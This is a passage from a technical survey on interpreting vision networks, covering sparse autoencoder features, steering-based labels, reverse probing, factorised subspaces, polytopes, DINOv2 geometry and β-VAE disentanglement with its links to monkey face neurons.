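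But this measure depends on how consistent a feature's context is, as well as its concept. A perfect detector for red would score low, because red things appear in all kinds of scenes. No score of this type can replace asking people to predict a feature's response, as Colin and colleagues did with their click test. However, that test didn't include single units for comparison.

A coherence score also doesn't measure what the dictionary leaves out. A list of every unit's activation is complete, whereas an SAE describes only ĥ and leaves the remainder h − ĥ uninterpreted. If the SAE explains 90 per cent of the variance, the remainder is still typically about a third as long as the centred activation vector, since √0.1 ≈ 0.32. The remainder could be noise, or it could contain features too rare for the dictionary to have learned. Filus and Pokuciński report reconstruction quality and the number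 of dead features alongside their scores, which is good practice because a dictionary could score well on coherence by leaving out whatever is hard to describe.

### What causes a feature to activate

People usually label SAE features as they do neurons, by looking at the images or patches that activate them most. In a vision transformer, this can go badly wrong because attention moves information between patches. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied a CLIP feature they call "despair". In one image, it activates most strongly on a patch of bare floor. They traced this activation back through the network to input patches showing spilled pills elsewhere in the image. The feature was active only when pills appeared together with a frowning face.

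To test such explanations, they started from a blank image and put back the original patches one by one, in order of importance. The feature's activation recovered faster when they ordered the patches by the traced contributions than by where the feature was most active. This held even for features whose strongest patches showed the right object, although the difference was smaller.

Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Before the ninth layer, they found few features whose strongest patches were in the wrong place. In layer 22, they found about 14, often for abstract concepts such as "three". Looking at the strongest patches is therefore good enough for most features, but the exceptions are concentrated in the late layers, where researchers would most like to find high-level concepts.

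Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, intervene on the feature itself. They work with models that combine a vision encoder with a language model, and proceed as follows:

1. Give the model a plain white image.
2. Add one SAE direction, multiplied by a constant, to the activation vector at every position in the vision encoder.
3. Ask the language model what it sees.

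The model's answer serves as the feature's label. As a control, adding random vectors of the same length, or the directions of other features, produced labels that fitted much worse. The directions therefore have specific effects on the model's answers.

To compare these labels with ordinary ones, the researchers generated an image from each label and measured how often it activated the feature more than a random photograph did. For Gemma 3, labels from steering succeeded 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 79.1 per cent for labels from the top images with the active regions highlighted, and 83.8 per cent for labels from both together. Steering alone is therefore the weaker method by this test, but it adds information that the top images lack.

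Steering is also less affected by incidental content in the pictures. In one example, the top-image label describes a bird perched on a branch, while steering yields only branches and berries. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features on which the two kinds of label differed most in how well they matched the active regions. In InternVL3, the second model, 125 of the highlighted-image labels named an animal when the feature was about the background. Covering everything outside the active regions reduced this to 19, and steering produced no such errors. The combined method, which did best in the drawing test, still produced 117 with highlighted images. The error rate among all features is presumably lower, since these 300 were chosen for their large disagreement.

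*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* likewise reports that SAE features can steer what a multimodal model writes. Steering is good evidence that a direction matters to the network, but steering with a white image doesn't show that the label covers everything the direction does, because the image has no other contents for the direction to interact with.

### Dictionaries that differ between runs

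If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) recovers a network's true features, a second SAE trained on the same activations should recover them too. But Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that two SAEs differing only in their random starting weights can learn substantially different features. Most of the detailed work on this problem concerns language models.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if one of that SAE's directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it (an angle of at most about 45 degrees). On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs. Many features reappeared in nearly all of them, and a smaller group in almost none.

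The unstable features mattered less. They were active at 0.18 per cent of positions on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones, and more often responded to superficial things such as word fragments. To make up for the difference in frequency, the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable ones still did far more damage to the rebuilt activations and the model's predictions.

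Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the main directions of variation among one SAE's unstable features accounted well for those of another. They argue that the SAEs find the same subspace but divide it up differently. The three directions at 120 degrees show how this can happen. If a second SAE finds the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees, the nearest directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so none of the original features reappears, but both sets span the same plane.

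If this reply is right, SAEs do find something real in the network, but we can no longer claim that each unstable feature is a natural unit, because several sets of directions would describe the subspace equally well. For those features, the subspace is the unit to interpret.

Other researchers have tried to make the features more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from many SAEs, removed duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed the activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE. For large vision models, *Archetypal SAE* (2025) ties the dictionary's directions to typical examples in the data, which restricts the directions that training can produce. It separated a rabbit's ears, face, body and paws, and gave a finer and more structured set of concepts than an ordinary TopK SAE.

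More training data also makes SAE features more reproducible. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens (pieces of text). Under a strict matching rule, only 2 per cent of features matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent after 50 million. But the SAE trained on 5 million tokens already preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that an SAE has found reproducible features. Automatic labels did not get steadily better with more data.

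A plausible label doesn't show that an SAE feature reflects something the network learned. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a study by Heap and others in which SAEs trained on transformers with random weights also produced features that an automatic method could plausibly describe. Like the untrained vision network that Klindt and colleagues tested, these transformers had learned nothing, so the apparent meaning must have come from the data and the design of the network. Without such a control, researchers can't tell how much of the clarity of SAE features is due to what the network learned.

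### Features that split and absorb others

The size of the dictionary also affects which features an SAE finds. A small dictionary may have one feature for dogs, while a larger one may have separate features for breeds such as poodles and terriers. Leask and others concluded from such differences that SAE features are not canonical units of analysis.

Splitting wouldn't matter much if the general feature stayed active alongside the specific ones, but the sparsity penalty discourages this. Suppose all dogs share a unit direction d and poodles add a perpendicular unit direction p, so a poodle's activation vector is d + p. An SAE could reconstruct this vector with a "dog" entry of 1 and a "curly coat" entry of 1, for a total activity of 2. Or it could use a "poodle" direction, (d + p)/√2, with a single entry of 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, but the second incurs a smaller penalty. The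 "dog" feature then stays at zero for poodles, even though it is active for other dogs.

Researchers call this absorption. The six lamp units in the scene network had the same problem, since none of them detected lamps in general. Absorption may be harder to notice, because the "dog" feature works so well on most dogs that nobody would think to test it on poodles. Ghosh and colleagues found that more training data did not consistently reduce absorption, as one would expect if the objective causes it. Matryoshka SAEs should reduce the problem, because their small first part has to describe poodles without a poodle feature, but the general features then depend on where the designer sets the boundaries between the parts.

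### Whether SAE features meet the conditions

SAE features do best on the requirement for meaningful axes. In principle, rotating a layer's activations makes no difference to an SAE, because its dictionary can rotate with them. SAEs are therefore useful even in layers without a privileged basis, such as a transformer's residual stream.

Sufficiency depends on how the activation vectors for a concept are arranged. Zhang and colleagues point out that a feature with a ReLU is active on one side of a flat boundary. It can separate a concept perfectly only if such a boundary can divide all the concept's examples from everything else. If other concepts surround the examples, a single feature can't do this, but several might enclose them, with the concept present only when all of those features are active. If other things lie between the concept's examples, no number of features can separate it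 this way, as could happen with a breed of dog whose examples are scattered among those of other breeds. So even with a perfect dictionary, one may have to read some concepts from several features together.

SAE features are more exclusive to single concepts than the original units are, at least in language models, but some are still shared between concepts. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, identified the 80 units in Gemma-2-2B that were most active for each of four parts of speech. About 38 per cent of these units were common to all four. The share fell to about 18 per cent for the features of a 16,000-entry SAE, and further for a 65,000-entry SAE. They also measured how distinct a unit's activations are for different concepts, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a set of texts covering 14 topics, the average rose from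 0.405 for the original units to 0.621 and 0.680 for the two SAEs.

TopK SAEs violate context-independence by design. Suppose a lamp feature has a value of 3 before the selection step, and k is 64. In a bare room, 3 is probably among the 64 largest values, so the feature stays active. In a cluttered room, 64 other features may exceed 3, which would set the lamp feature to zero even though the lamp is just as visible. A zero can therefore mean that there is no lamp or that 64 other features had larger values. ReLU SAEs have no such selection step, but interference can still reduce a feature's value when several features are present, as in the examples from Cui and colleagues.

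The contributions of SAE features to the rebuilt vector add up exactly, because the decoder is a sum. But later layers can compare or multiply features just as they can units, so a better dictionary can't guarantee that the features' effects on the output will add up. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to remove one concept from a model while leaving the others intact. Zeroing the relevant SAE features worked better than zeroing ordinary units in only 19 of 40 comparisons. With their more selective method, which reduces an activation only to the extent that its value is typical of the unwanted concept, SAE features did better in 38 of 40. This method requires knowing how each feature's activations are distributed for every concept, which takes more than a single label per feature.

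## Codes that have to be read jointly

A sparse autoencoder gives people different pieces of a layer to read, but they still read them one at a time. Some representations don't suit reading one piece at a time, however well the pieces are chosen. A network might place all pictures of red apples close together in activation space without having a direction for "red", or spread an object's pose over many units that also carry its identity. In such cases it can make more sense to interpret groups of images, sets of directions or regions of activation space.

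### What the images in a cluster share

A linear probe predicts one label at a time, and testing every combination of labels is impractical because most combinations are too rare to provide enough examples. Laina and colleagues therefore reverse the prediction, in a method they call quantised reverse probing:

1. Run a large set of images through the network and record an activation vector for each.
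2. Sort the vectors into K clusters with K-means, which gives every image a cluster number.
3. Label the images with as many concepts as possible, using other trained networks to supply most of the labels.
4. Train a linear model to predict an image's cluster number from all its labels at once, and test it on new images.

The score is the mutual information between the clusters and the labels:

I(cluster; labels) = H(cluster) − H(cluster | labels)

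H(cluster) is the uncertainty about which cluster an image belongs to, and H(cluster | labels) is the uncertainty that remains once the labels are known. H(cluster | labels) is unknown, so Laina and her co-authors substitute the linear model's average error (its cross-entropy), which cannot be smaller than the true value. Apart from sampling error, the method can therefore underestimate the information but not overestimate it.

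Suppose there are four clusters of equal size, one each for red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. H(cluster) is then 2 bits. Knowing the colour leaves two possible clusters, so colour labels alone give a score of 1 bit. Colour and shape labels together identify the cluster and give the full 2 bits. A linear model can identify the cluster by giving the red-square cluster one point for "red" and one for "square", since only red squares get both points.

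All four coloured-shape codes discussed earlier would score 2 bits, even the product code, in which no weighted sum of the units gives the shape. A high score therefore means that the labels can describe how the network groups images, but not that each label has its own direction, let alone its own unit.

Laina and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet's training images, with labels for objects, scenes, materials, textures, colours and photographic style. Because the information rises with the number of clusters, they used K = 1,000 for every network and scaled the scores to a maximum of 100. The table gives some of their results. Every network in it except the last learned without labels.

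| Network | Accuracy of a linear probe for ImageNet categories | Reverse-probing score |
|---|---|---|
| PCL-v2, ResNet-50 | 67.6% | 68.9 |
| OBoW, ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 71.5 |
| MoCo-v3, ResNet-50 | 74.6% | 71.5 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 75.3% | 68.7 |
| MoCo-v3, vision transformer | 76.7% | 79.1 |
| DINO, vision transformer | 78.2% | 81.5 |
| ResNet-50 trained with labels | not given | 83.2 |

Across the ResNets, linear-probe accuracy and reverse-probing scores correlate strongly but rank the models differently. DINO's linear probe is almost eight points more accurate than PCL-v2's, yet their reverse-probing scores are about equal. Taking related scores into account, Laina and colleagues rank MoCo-v3 first among the self-supervised ResNets, followed by DeepCluster-v2 and OBoW. Switching from a ResNet to a vision transformer raised DINO's linear accuracy by 3 points and its reverse-probing score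 by 13.

Methods that cluster images during training, such as PCL-v2 and OBoW, tended to score higher than others with similar linear accuracy. Reverse probing also starts by clustering, so part of their advantage may come from tighter clusters rather than more meaningful ones.

The method also shows which combinations of concepts matter. In one network, the ImageNet label "French horn" fitted two clusters. The linear model distinguished them much better once it also had labels for people, faces and hands. An ordinary probe for "French horn" would have missed this difference.

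The result is a weighted list of labels for each cluster, such as "French horn" and "person". There are a thousand of these lists, and each image belongs to only one cluster, so the lists don't explain how the network would represent a new combination. Someone could also argue that linear directions are enough, but they would need a direction for every combination. "Red square" does have its own direction, even in the product code, where the sum of the two units is highest for red squares.

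### Whether people can learn the clusters

A cluster might also make sense to people without matching any available label. Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, tested this by showing participants ten random images from a cluster and asking which of two new images belonged with them. A cluster's learnability is the share of correct answers. Because the examples were random, this is a broader test than the experiments on single units, which mostly used the images that activated a unit most strongly.

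To measure describability, the researchers replaced the ten images with a short written description. They tested clusters from two self-supervised networks, SeLa and MoCo, each of which had divided ImageNet's images into 3,000 clusters. They also calculated each cluster's purity, which is 1 if all its images have the same ImageNet label and falls as the labels become more mixed. These are the results for MoCo, where guessing would give 50 per cent:

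| Purity | Learnability, wrong image chosen at random | Learnability, wrong image from the most similar cluster | Describability, with descriptions by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 89.8% | 56.8% | 78.3% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 96.5% | 62.5% | 96.5% |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 99.2% | 74.8% | 98.5% |

Clusters with a purity of 0.5 to 0.6 don't correspond to any one ImageNet category, but people learned them almost perfectly when the wrong image was chosen at random. Comparing clusters only with existing labels would therefore undercount the ones people can understand.

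People did much worse when the wrong image came from the most similar cluster. With three times as many clusters as ImageNet categories, some clusters are bound to divide a familiar concept. Some of these divisions are easy to see, as when SeLa separated portraits of snow leopards from pictures of the whole animal, and indoor from beach volleyball. In most cases, though, participants could learn roughly what a cluster was about but not where its boundaries were.

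A description sometimes worked better than examples. For SeLa's least pure clusters, accuracy was 84 per cent with descriptions and 72 per cent with images, partly because "low quality photo" is clearer than ten blurry pictures of different things. Laina and colleagues also generated descriptions automatically, using a program that captioned every image and chose the caption most similar to the others in its cluster and least similar to those elsewhere. Accuracy with these captions was within six percentage points of accuracy with human descriptions at every level of purity.

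### Factors with separate subspaces

Clustering treats each activation vector as a whole, but many vectors can be divided into parts. Some parts need more than one direction. An object's pose, for example, includes three angles of rotation. Pose and identity can still be separated if they occupy different subspaces, each consisting of all the weighted sums of a few directions.

Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, measure this separation by changing one factor of a scene at a time. Suppose that factor is the background:

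1. Show the same scene with ten backgrounds and measure how much the activation vectors vary, adding up the variance over all units. The average over many scenes is V.
2. Average the activation vectors for each scene over its backgrounds, which leaves only the differences due to other factors.
3. Find the main directions that account for 90 per cent of the variance among these averages. They define the subspace for the other factors.
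4. Measure how much of V lies inside that subspace, and call it V_shared.

With V_all as the variance over all the images, the two scores are

factorisation = 1 − V_shared / V

invariance = 1 − V / V_all.

For example, if V_all is 10, V is 2 and V_shared is 0.5, invariance is 0.8 and factorisation is 0.75. A network could raise its invariance by responding less to the background, but it would lose information about the background. If it instead moved the remaining 0.5 out of the shared subspace, factorisation would rise to 1, and the background information would still be available but would no longer interfere with the other factors. If two factors have one direction each, at an angle θ, factorisation is 1 − cos²θ, which is 1 at right angles and 0.75 at 60 degrees.

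In recordings from monkeys, both factorisation and invariance for object identity increased from V4, a middle stage of the visual system, to the inferior temporal cortex, a later one. To test whether factorisation matters, Lindsey and Issa rotated the average recorded responses to the 64 objects so that differences between objects lay along the directions in which responses to any one object varied most. This reduced factorisation but left invariance unchanged. A decoder then became much worse at identifying the objects, so invariance alone could not explain its earlier success.

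They also tested a wide range of vision networks on 4,000 images, made by varying the background, lighting, object pose and viewpoint of 100 scenes. Trained networks had higher factorisation for all four factors than an untrained ResNet-50. They were also generally more invariant to background and lighting, but less invariant to pose and viewpoint. So training seems to make networks separate pose and viewpoint from other information rather than discard them.

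Networks with higher factorisation also tended to predict brain activity and behaviour better, across 12 datasets from monkeys and humans. Invariance to pose or viewpoint had no consistent relationship with these predictions. As Lindsey and Issa point out, this evidence is mainly correlational, so it doesn't show that increasing a network's factorisation would make it more like a brain.

None of this makes single units readable. Rotating a layer's axes doesn't change the factorisation score, so the same score could come from units that each represent one factor or from units that all represent several. The rotated code for coloured shapes gets a perfect score, although neither of its units can be read alone. Lindsey and Issa say that their definition requires separate subspaces but not separate neurons.

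A high score doesn't even guarantee that a linear probe can read a factor. In the product code, changing the shape affects only the second unit, while the colours' averages differ only in the first. Shape therefore gets a perfect score, although no linear probe can recover it.

This analysis gives a reader a set of directions for each factor, so pose, for example, can be studied or ignored as a whole. It requires images in which one factor varies while the rest stay the same, and the experimenter has to choose the factors in advance. However, Lindsey and Issa got similar results for pose and viewpoint from natural films, where nobody controls the factors exactly. People who favour linear directions have little reason to object to the analysis, since a subspace is made of them, but there may be no natural way to choose axes within the subspace, as with three-dimensional rotation.

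### Regions with different linear rules

A more flexible probe may still recover a property that no weighted sum can. Allen (2021), in *Neural Networks and Denotation*, tried this on a small network that had learned to choose which chess piece to move. A linear probe on the network's activations predicted with 77 per cent accuracy whether White had more material, and a convolutional probe reached 81 per cent. White had more material on about 76 per cent of the boards, so the linear probe barely improved on always answering yes. The convolutional probe did better, but it may have computed the answer itself from whatever information about the board the activations preserved.

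Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, avoid this problem by studying the non-linear steps the network already takes. As in the earlier example with three units, ReLU units divide an activation space into regions according to which of them are on. Later units' boundaries bend where they meet those of earlier units, and the resulting flat-sided regions are polytopes. Within a region r, the same later units are always on, so the rest of the network follows one linear rule:

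output = Aᵣx + bᵣ

where x is the activation vector, and Aᵣ and bᵣ are weights and constants that differ between regions. Writing a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off gives the region's spline code.

An earlier example used the score ReLU(c + s) + ReLU(−c − s) − 1 to reward red squares and blue circles. Its two ReLU units create two regions:

| Region | Spline code | Rule for the score | Effect of increasing s |
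|---|---|---|---|
| c + s > 0 | 1, 0 | c + s − 1 | Raises the score |
| c + s < 0 | 0, 1 | −c − s − 1 | Lowers the score |

The effect of s therefore depends on the region, which is why the shape unit raised the score for red shapes and lowered it for blue ones.

The length of an activation vector also affects what it represents, not only how strongly. When Black and colleagues scaled up InceptionV1's activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah, even though scaling doesn't change the vector's direction.

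There are far too many regions to label individually, but neighbouring regions usually differ in whether a single unit is on or off, so their rules are similar. Black and colleagues suggest treating groups of nearby regions as the units of meaning, and they tested three predictions.

"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" predicted that a direction with several meanings would pass through several regions that each have one meaning. When the researchers clustered activation vectors from InceptionV1 and GPT-2, most clusters appeared to have a single meaning, such as one type of animal. Clustering GPT-2's spline codes also produced meaningful groups, even though the codes record only which units are on. These results depend on the researchers' own judgement of the examples.

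The second prediction was that regions would be more tightly packed between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The measure of packing was the number of units that differed between two images' spline codes, divided by the distance between their activation vectors. The prediction held in trained InceptionV1, especially in later layers, but not in an untrained network. The difference was small, though statistically significant.

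They also predicted that scaling an activation vector would change the network's answer where it crossed many boundaries. This was only partly right. Boundaries were densest when they scaled the vector down towards zero, but scaling it up also changed the answer, often where there were few boundaries.

Polytopes describe a ReLU network's computation exactly, but they are hard to use and don't give readers the short list of parts that made single units attractive. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of units, and a network with smooth activation functions doesn't have sharp regions. Black and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet know how to turn regions into features that people can understand independently.

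The same experiments also provide some of the best evidence for linear directions, since directions found by non-negative matrix factorisation mostly had a single meaning in both networks, even across different regions. If features rarely interfere, directions should work almost everywhere, and there would be little need for polytopes. Black and colleagues reply that every combination of features interferes in its own way and may switch on different units. Even a complete dictionary of features would then not be enough to predict the network's behaviour.

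### The geometry of DINOv2

The case for linear directions needs more than a few directions with clear meanings. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states the linear-direction hypothesis precisely and examines it in DINOv2. As in the superposition hypothesis, an activation vector is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its strength. There must be many more directions than dimensions, any two must be nearly perpendicular, and only a few strengths can be non-zero for a given vector.

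An SAE with 32,000 directions was trained on a layer with 768 dimensions, with about eight directions allowed to be active at each position. It explained more than 88 per cent of the variance, which strongly supports the idea that a few directions can describe most of a vector. The directions were spread over many units, so they could not be read from single units.

Other findings fitted less well. Three directions, for the left, right and bottom of the image, were active throughout the dataset, so position isn't encoded sparsely. The directions as a whole were further from perpendicular than random ones, and those most useful for a single task, such as outlining objects or estimating depth, were especially similar to each other. Some pairs were almost opposite in direction and had opposite meanings, such as white shirts and black shirts. The vectors from a single image formed a smooth, low-dimensional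 set, even after the researchers removed information about position.

Some of this may be due to the SAE. Its strengths can't be negative, so a direction with meaningful positive and negative ends has to appear as two opposite entries. Each entry also has to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, which would make the entries more alike if those vectors have something in common. Fel and colleagues also suggest that an SAE assigns more entries to the directions along which activations vary most. The opposite pairs therefore aren't much of a problem for linear directions, but the constant position signals count against strict sparsity.

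DINOv2 also has features that make sense only in relation to other parts of the image. For classes such as rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important features was active almost everywhere except on the animal. This activation disappeared when the researchers removed the animal from the image, so the feature meant something like "there is a rabbit, but not here" rather than just "background".

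Fel and colleagues propose an alternative, the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, which starts from how attention works. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The outputs of different heads are then added together. An activation vector might therefore be a sum of several averages, such as

a = (0.9 × rabbit + 0.1 × cat) + (0.7 × brown + 0.3 × white).

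The possible averages within each pair of brackets form a bounded shape whose corners are the named examples, or archetypes. The set of all sums of one point from each shape is called a Minkowski sum. A concept would then be a region near certain archetypes rather than a direction that continues indefinitely.

On this view, the weight for "rabbit" can't increase unless the weight for "cat" decreases, so the two have to be read together. The "rabbit" weight also can't go above 1, so pushing an activation vector far enough in the "rabbit" direction would take it outside the region the network normally uses.

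A description in terms of archetypes, such as "mostly rabbit among the animals and mostly brown among the colours", would be easy to understand, but the archetypes would be harder to find. Adding the same vector to "rabbit" and "cat" and subtracting it from "brown" and "white" leaves all the sums unchanged, so the activations alone don't determine exactly where the archetypes are.

Attention gives the hypothesis some support, but a transformer block also contains a multilayer perceptron, whose output needn't be an average. And the vectors a head averages come from the current image, so they needn't match a fixed set of archetypes that people can name.

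Defenders of linear directions can also rewrite the rabbit example. With r as the weight for "rabbit" and w as the weight for "brown", it becomes

a = (cat + white) + r × (rabbit − cat) + w × (brown − white).

This is a fixed vector plus two ordinary directions, with r and w limited to between 0 and 1. If the two directions aren't parallel, linear probes can recover both weights. The difference between the two accounts matters more when someone changes the activations so that r or w falls outside that range, or when a shape has so many corners that different sets of weights give the same point. For instance, the centre of a square is halfway between either pair of opposite corners, so its position doesn't determine which two archetypes the network has mixed.

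## Training networks so that units line up with concepts

The methods so far interpret a trained network without changing it. Researchers can also change the training so that single units become easier to interpret. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) calls such methods active and the analysis of trained networks passive. An active method has to favour some axes over others, and unlabelled images alone give no reason to do so.

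### Two codes behind the same images

Suppose a graphics program draws each image from two independent numbers, z₁ for an object's size and z₂ for its brightness. Both follow a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The probability density of a pair is then proportional to

exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2),

which depends only on the pair's distance from the origin. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two new numbers,

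u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

The variables u₁ and u₂ have the same joint density as size and brightness, so they are also independent standard Gaussians. A second program could start from u₁ and u₂, rotate them back into size and brightness, and draw each image as often as the first program does. Its underlying factors would be u₁ and u₂, each of which changes both size and brightness. Someone who has only the images can't tell which program made them. A code that separates the factors of one program therefore mixes those of the other.

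Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that any two or more independent factors with a probability density can be transformed in infinitely many ways so that each new factor depends on all the old ones, while their joint distribution stays the same. Gaussian factors are the easiest case. Uniformly distributed pairs fill a square, so rotating them directly changes their distribution, but one can keep it the same by converting each number into a Gaussian, rotating the pair and converting back. According to *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a similar result probably holds for factors that aren't independent.

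Disentangling may still work in practice, because real images may have structure that a method can exploit. But the method has to assume that structure, and it will find the right factors only if the assumption is true of the data.

### What a β-VAE adds

A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a few latent units and rebuilds the image from them. Its encoder gives each latent unit a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The program then draws a random value from that Gaussian, and the decoder has to work with the drawn values. The β-VAE changes the weight of one term in the objective, which *ControlVAE* (2020) writes as

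L = E[log p(x|z)] − β·KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

Training maximises L. The first term is high when the decoder rebuilds the image x well from the sampled values z. The second penalises the distance between the encoder's distribution, q(z|x), and a fixed distribution, p(z), normally a set of independent standard Gaussians. An ordinary VAE has β = 1, and a β-VAE uses a larger value.

For a single unit, the KL term equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). A unit that does not depend on the image can keep μ = 0 and σ = 1, which makes the term zero. For a unit with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the term is 2.3, so training favours these values only if the improvement in reconstruction outweighs this penalty.

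The β-VAE's penalty favours particular axes, even though p(z) is unchanged by rotation, because the encoder adds noise to each unit separately. Suppose rebuilding the image requires size to within a standard deviation of 0.1 but brightness only to within 0.5. A code with one unit for each can use exactly those noise levels. In a rotated code, noise in either unit affects both size and brightness, so both units need a standard deviation of 0.1, and the average penalty is about 1.5 higher. If size and brightness needed the same precision, the penalty would be the same for both codes. So the β-VAE's extra assumption is roughly that some factors matter more than others for rebuilding the image.

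A larger β also makes reconstructions worse. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) tries to avoid this by replacing the penalty with γ·|KL − C| and gradually raising the target capacity C, so that the code can represent more factors as training goes on. On images of simple coloured shapes, this produced good reconstructions and separate units for position, size, shape, rotation and colour. But a schedule set by hand is hard to control and may do harm on other data, according to *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (2024), which uses a diffusion model to increase the capacity automatically.

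Locatello and colleagues tested how reliable such methods are. They trained 12,600 models, covering every combination of six kinds of VAE, seven data sets, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, and scored them on six measures of disentanglement. The choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variance in the scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent. The other 41 per cent came from the random seed. In many cases, a lucky seed was enough for a model with a poor setting to outscore one with a good setting.

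Researchers could not reliably recognise the lucky runs without labels, because reconstruction error and other label-free scores had no consistent relationship with disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues also used labels to pick the best setting, then compared a model trained with that setting to a randomly chosen model. The model with the picked setting did at least as well 80.7 per cent of the time on the data set and measure used to pick it, 59.3 per cent on a different data set, and 54.9 per cent when both the data set and the measure differed. Anyone with enough labels to choose the setting on their own data could use those labels in training instead.

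Most of the methods try to keep correlation low, but even this was a problem. Stronger penalties made the sampled values less correlated, but they generally made the means, which people use as the code, more correlated.

Locatello and colleagues fixed the settings in advance, so some of the methods might do better with different ones. The data sets were also simple, mostly small shapes, toys and rendered objects. Settings that worked on one set of shapes also worked on a coloured version of it but not on the other data sets, which is a reason to doubt that success on controlled images predicts success on ordinary photographs.

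### Single neurons in a monkey's face area

The autoencoders mentioned earlier in connection with monkey neurons were β-VAEs. In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) reused recordings from two macaques that had looked at 2,100 photographs of faces. They trained β-VAEs on mirror images of nearly the same photographs. They then predicted each neuron's firing rate from a model's latent units, using a regression that favours a few large weights. The alignment score is 1 if the prediction relies on a single latent unit and 0 if all the units contribute equally.

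The β-VAEs had higher alignment scores than ordinary VAEs, autoencoders, principal components, a face-recognition network and a largely hand-built model of faces. Their scores were about the same as those of equally small sets of real neurons compared with the whole population. Alignment rose with disentanglement, with a correlation of 0.96.

Higgins and colleagues also used the neurons to rebuild faces that the model had never seen. They estimated each latent unit from its best-matching neuron and passed the estimates to the decoder. With a β-VAE, 12 neurons were enough for recognisable faces. An ordinary VAE needed 27 neurons and an ordinary autoencoder needed 30, and the autoencoder's faces were still worse than the β-VAE's.

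To check whether the neurons' own axes mattered, the researchers replaced the neurons with random mixtures of them. Alignment fell almost to the level of a random baseline. But the mixtures had only positive weights, so each was an average over the whole population, and the mixtures must have resembled one another. A random rotation would have been a fairer test, because it preserves the distances between the responses to different faces.

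The match also covers only part of what the neurons do. A single latent unit explained more than half as much variance as all 50 dimensions of the hand-built model for only about 10 per cent of the neurons. The β-VAE in the labelling study had 11 informative units, and 300 people chose a label for each from 17 options. On average, 32 per cent agreed on the most popular label, compared with 12 per cent expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 11 to 71 per cent across units, so some had a fairly clear meaning, such as smiling, and others had hardly any.

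All the photographs were greyscale, frontal views of faces without beards or strong expressions. Higgins and colleagues attribute the small number of units to the size and imperfect alignment of this data set, and report that a more suitable set of faces gave at least twice as many units. It is harder to answer Klindt and colleagues' finding that clusters of activity matched the β-VAEs even better than single neurons did.

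### Units that cannot go below zero

If neurons do represent separate factors, a possible reason is that firing rates can't be negative and firing costs energy. The coloured shapes show how this could work. Add to each unit the smallest constant that keeps it from going negative, and measure the cost of a code as the sum of its squared activations, averaged over the four images:

| Code | Activations | Average cost |
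|---|---|---|
| Separate | c + 1 and s + 1 | 4 |
| Rotated | (c − s)/√2 + √2 and (c + s)/√2 + √2 | 6 |
| Combination | √2 for the combination present, 0 for the other three | 2 |

The rotated code has a higher cost than the separate one because its units have a wider range and need larger constants. The range is wider only because the factors' extreme values can occur together. If the joint values of two continuous factors filled a disc instead of a square, rotating them would not change the cost.

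The combination code uses even less energy, yet it keeps every pair of images at least as far apart as the closest pair in the other two codes. But it needs a unit for every combination, so a layer soon runs out of units as factors are added. Non-negativity and low energy use therefore favour separate factors over rotated ones, but a layer with enough units may do better with detectors for whole combinations.

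Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, apply the same constraint to artificial networks. Contrastive learning makes two altered copies of an image and trains a network to give them similar vectors, while pushing the vectors for different images apart. In the version they analyse, the loss is

−2·E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²],

where x⁺ is another copy of the same image and x⁻ comes from an independent one. The loss depends only on products of vectors, which don't change when all the vectors rotate together, so ordinary contrastive learning has no reason to prefer any axes. Wang and colleagues pass the final vector through a ReLU. If two images have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), rotating by 45 degrees would turn the second into (−0.71, 0.71), which the ReLU rules out. The two units can still swap places, but that doesn't affect how readable they are.

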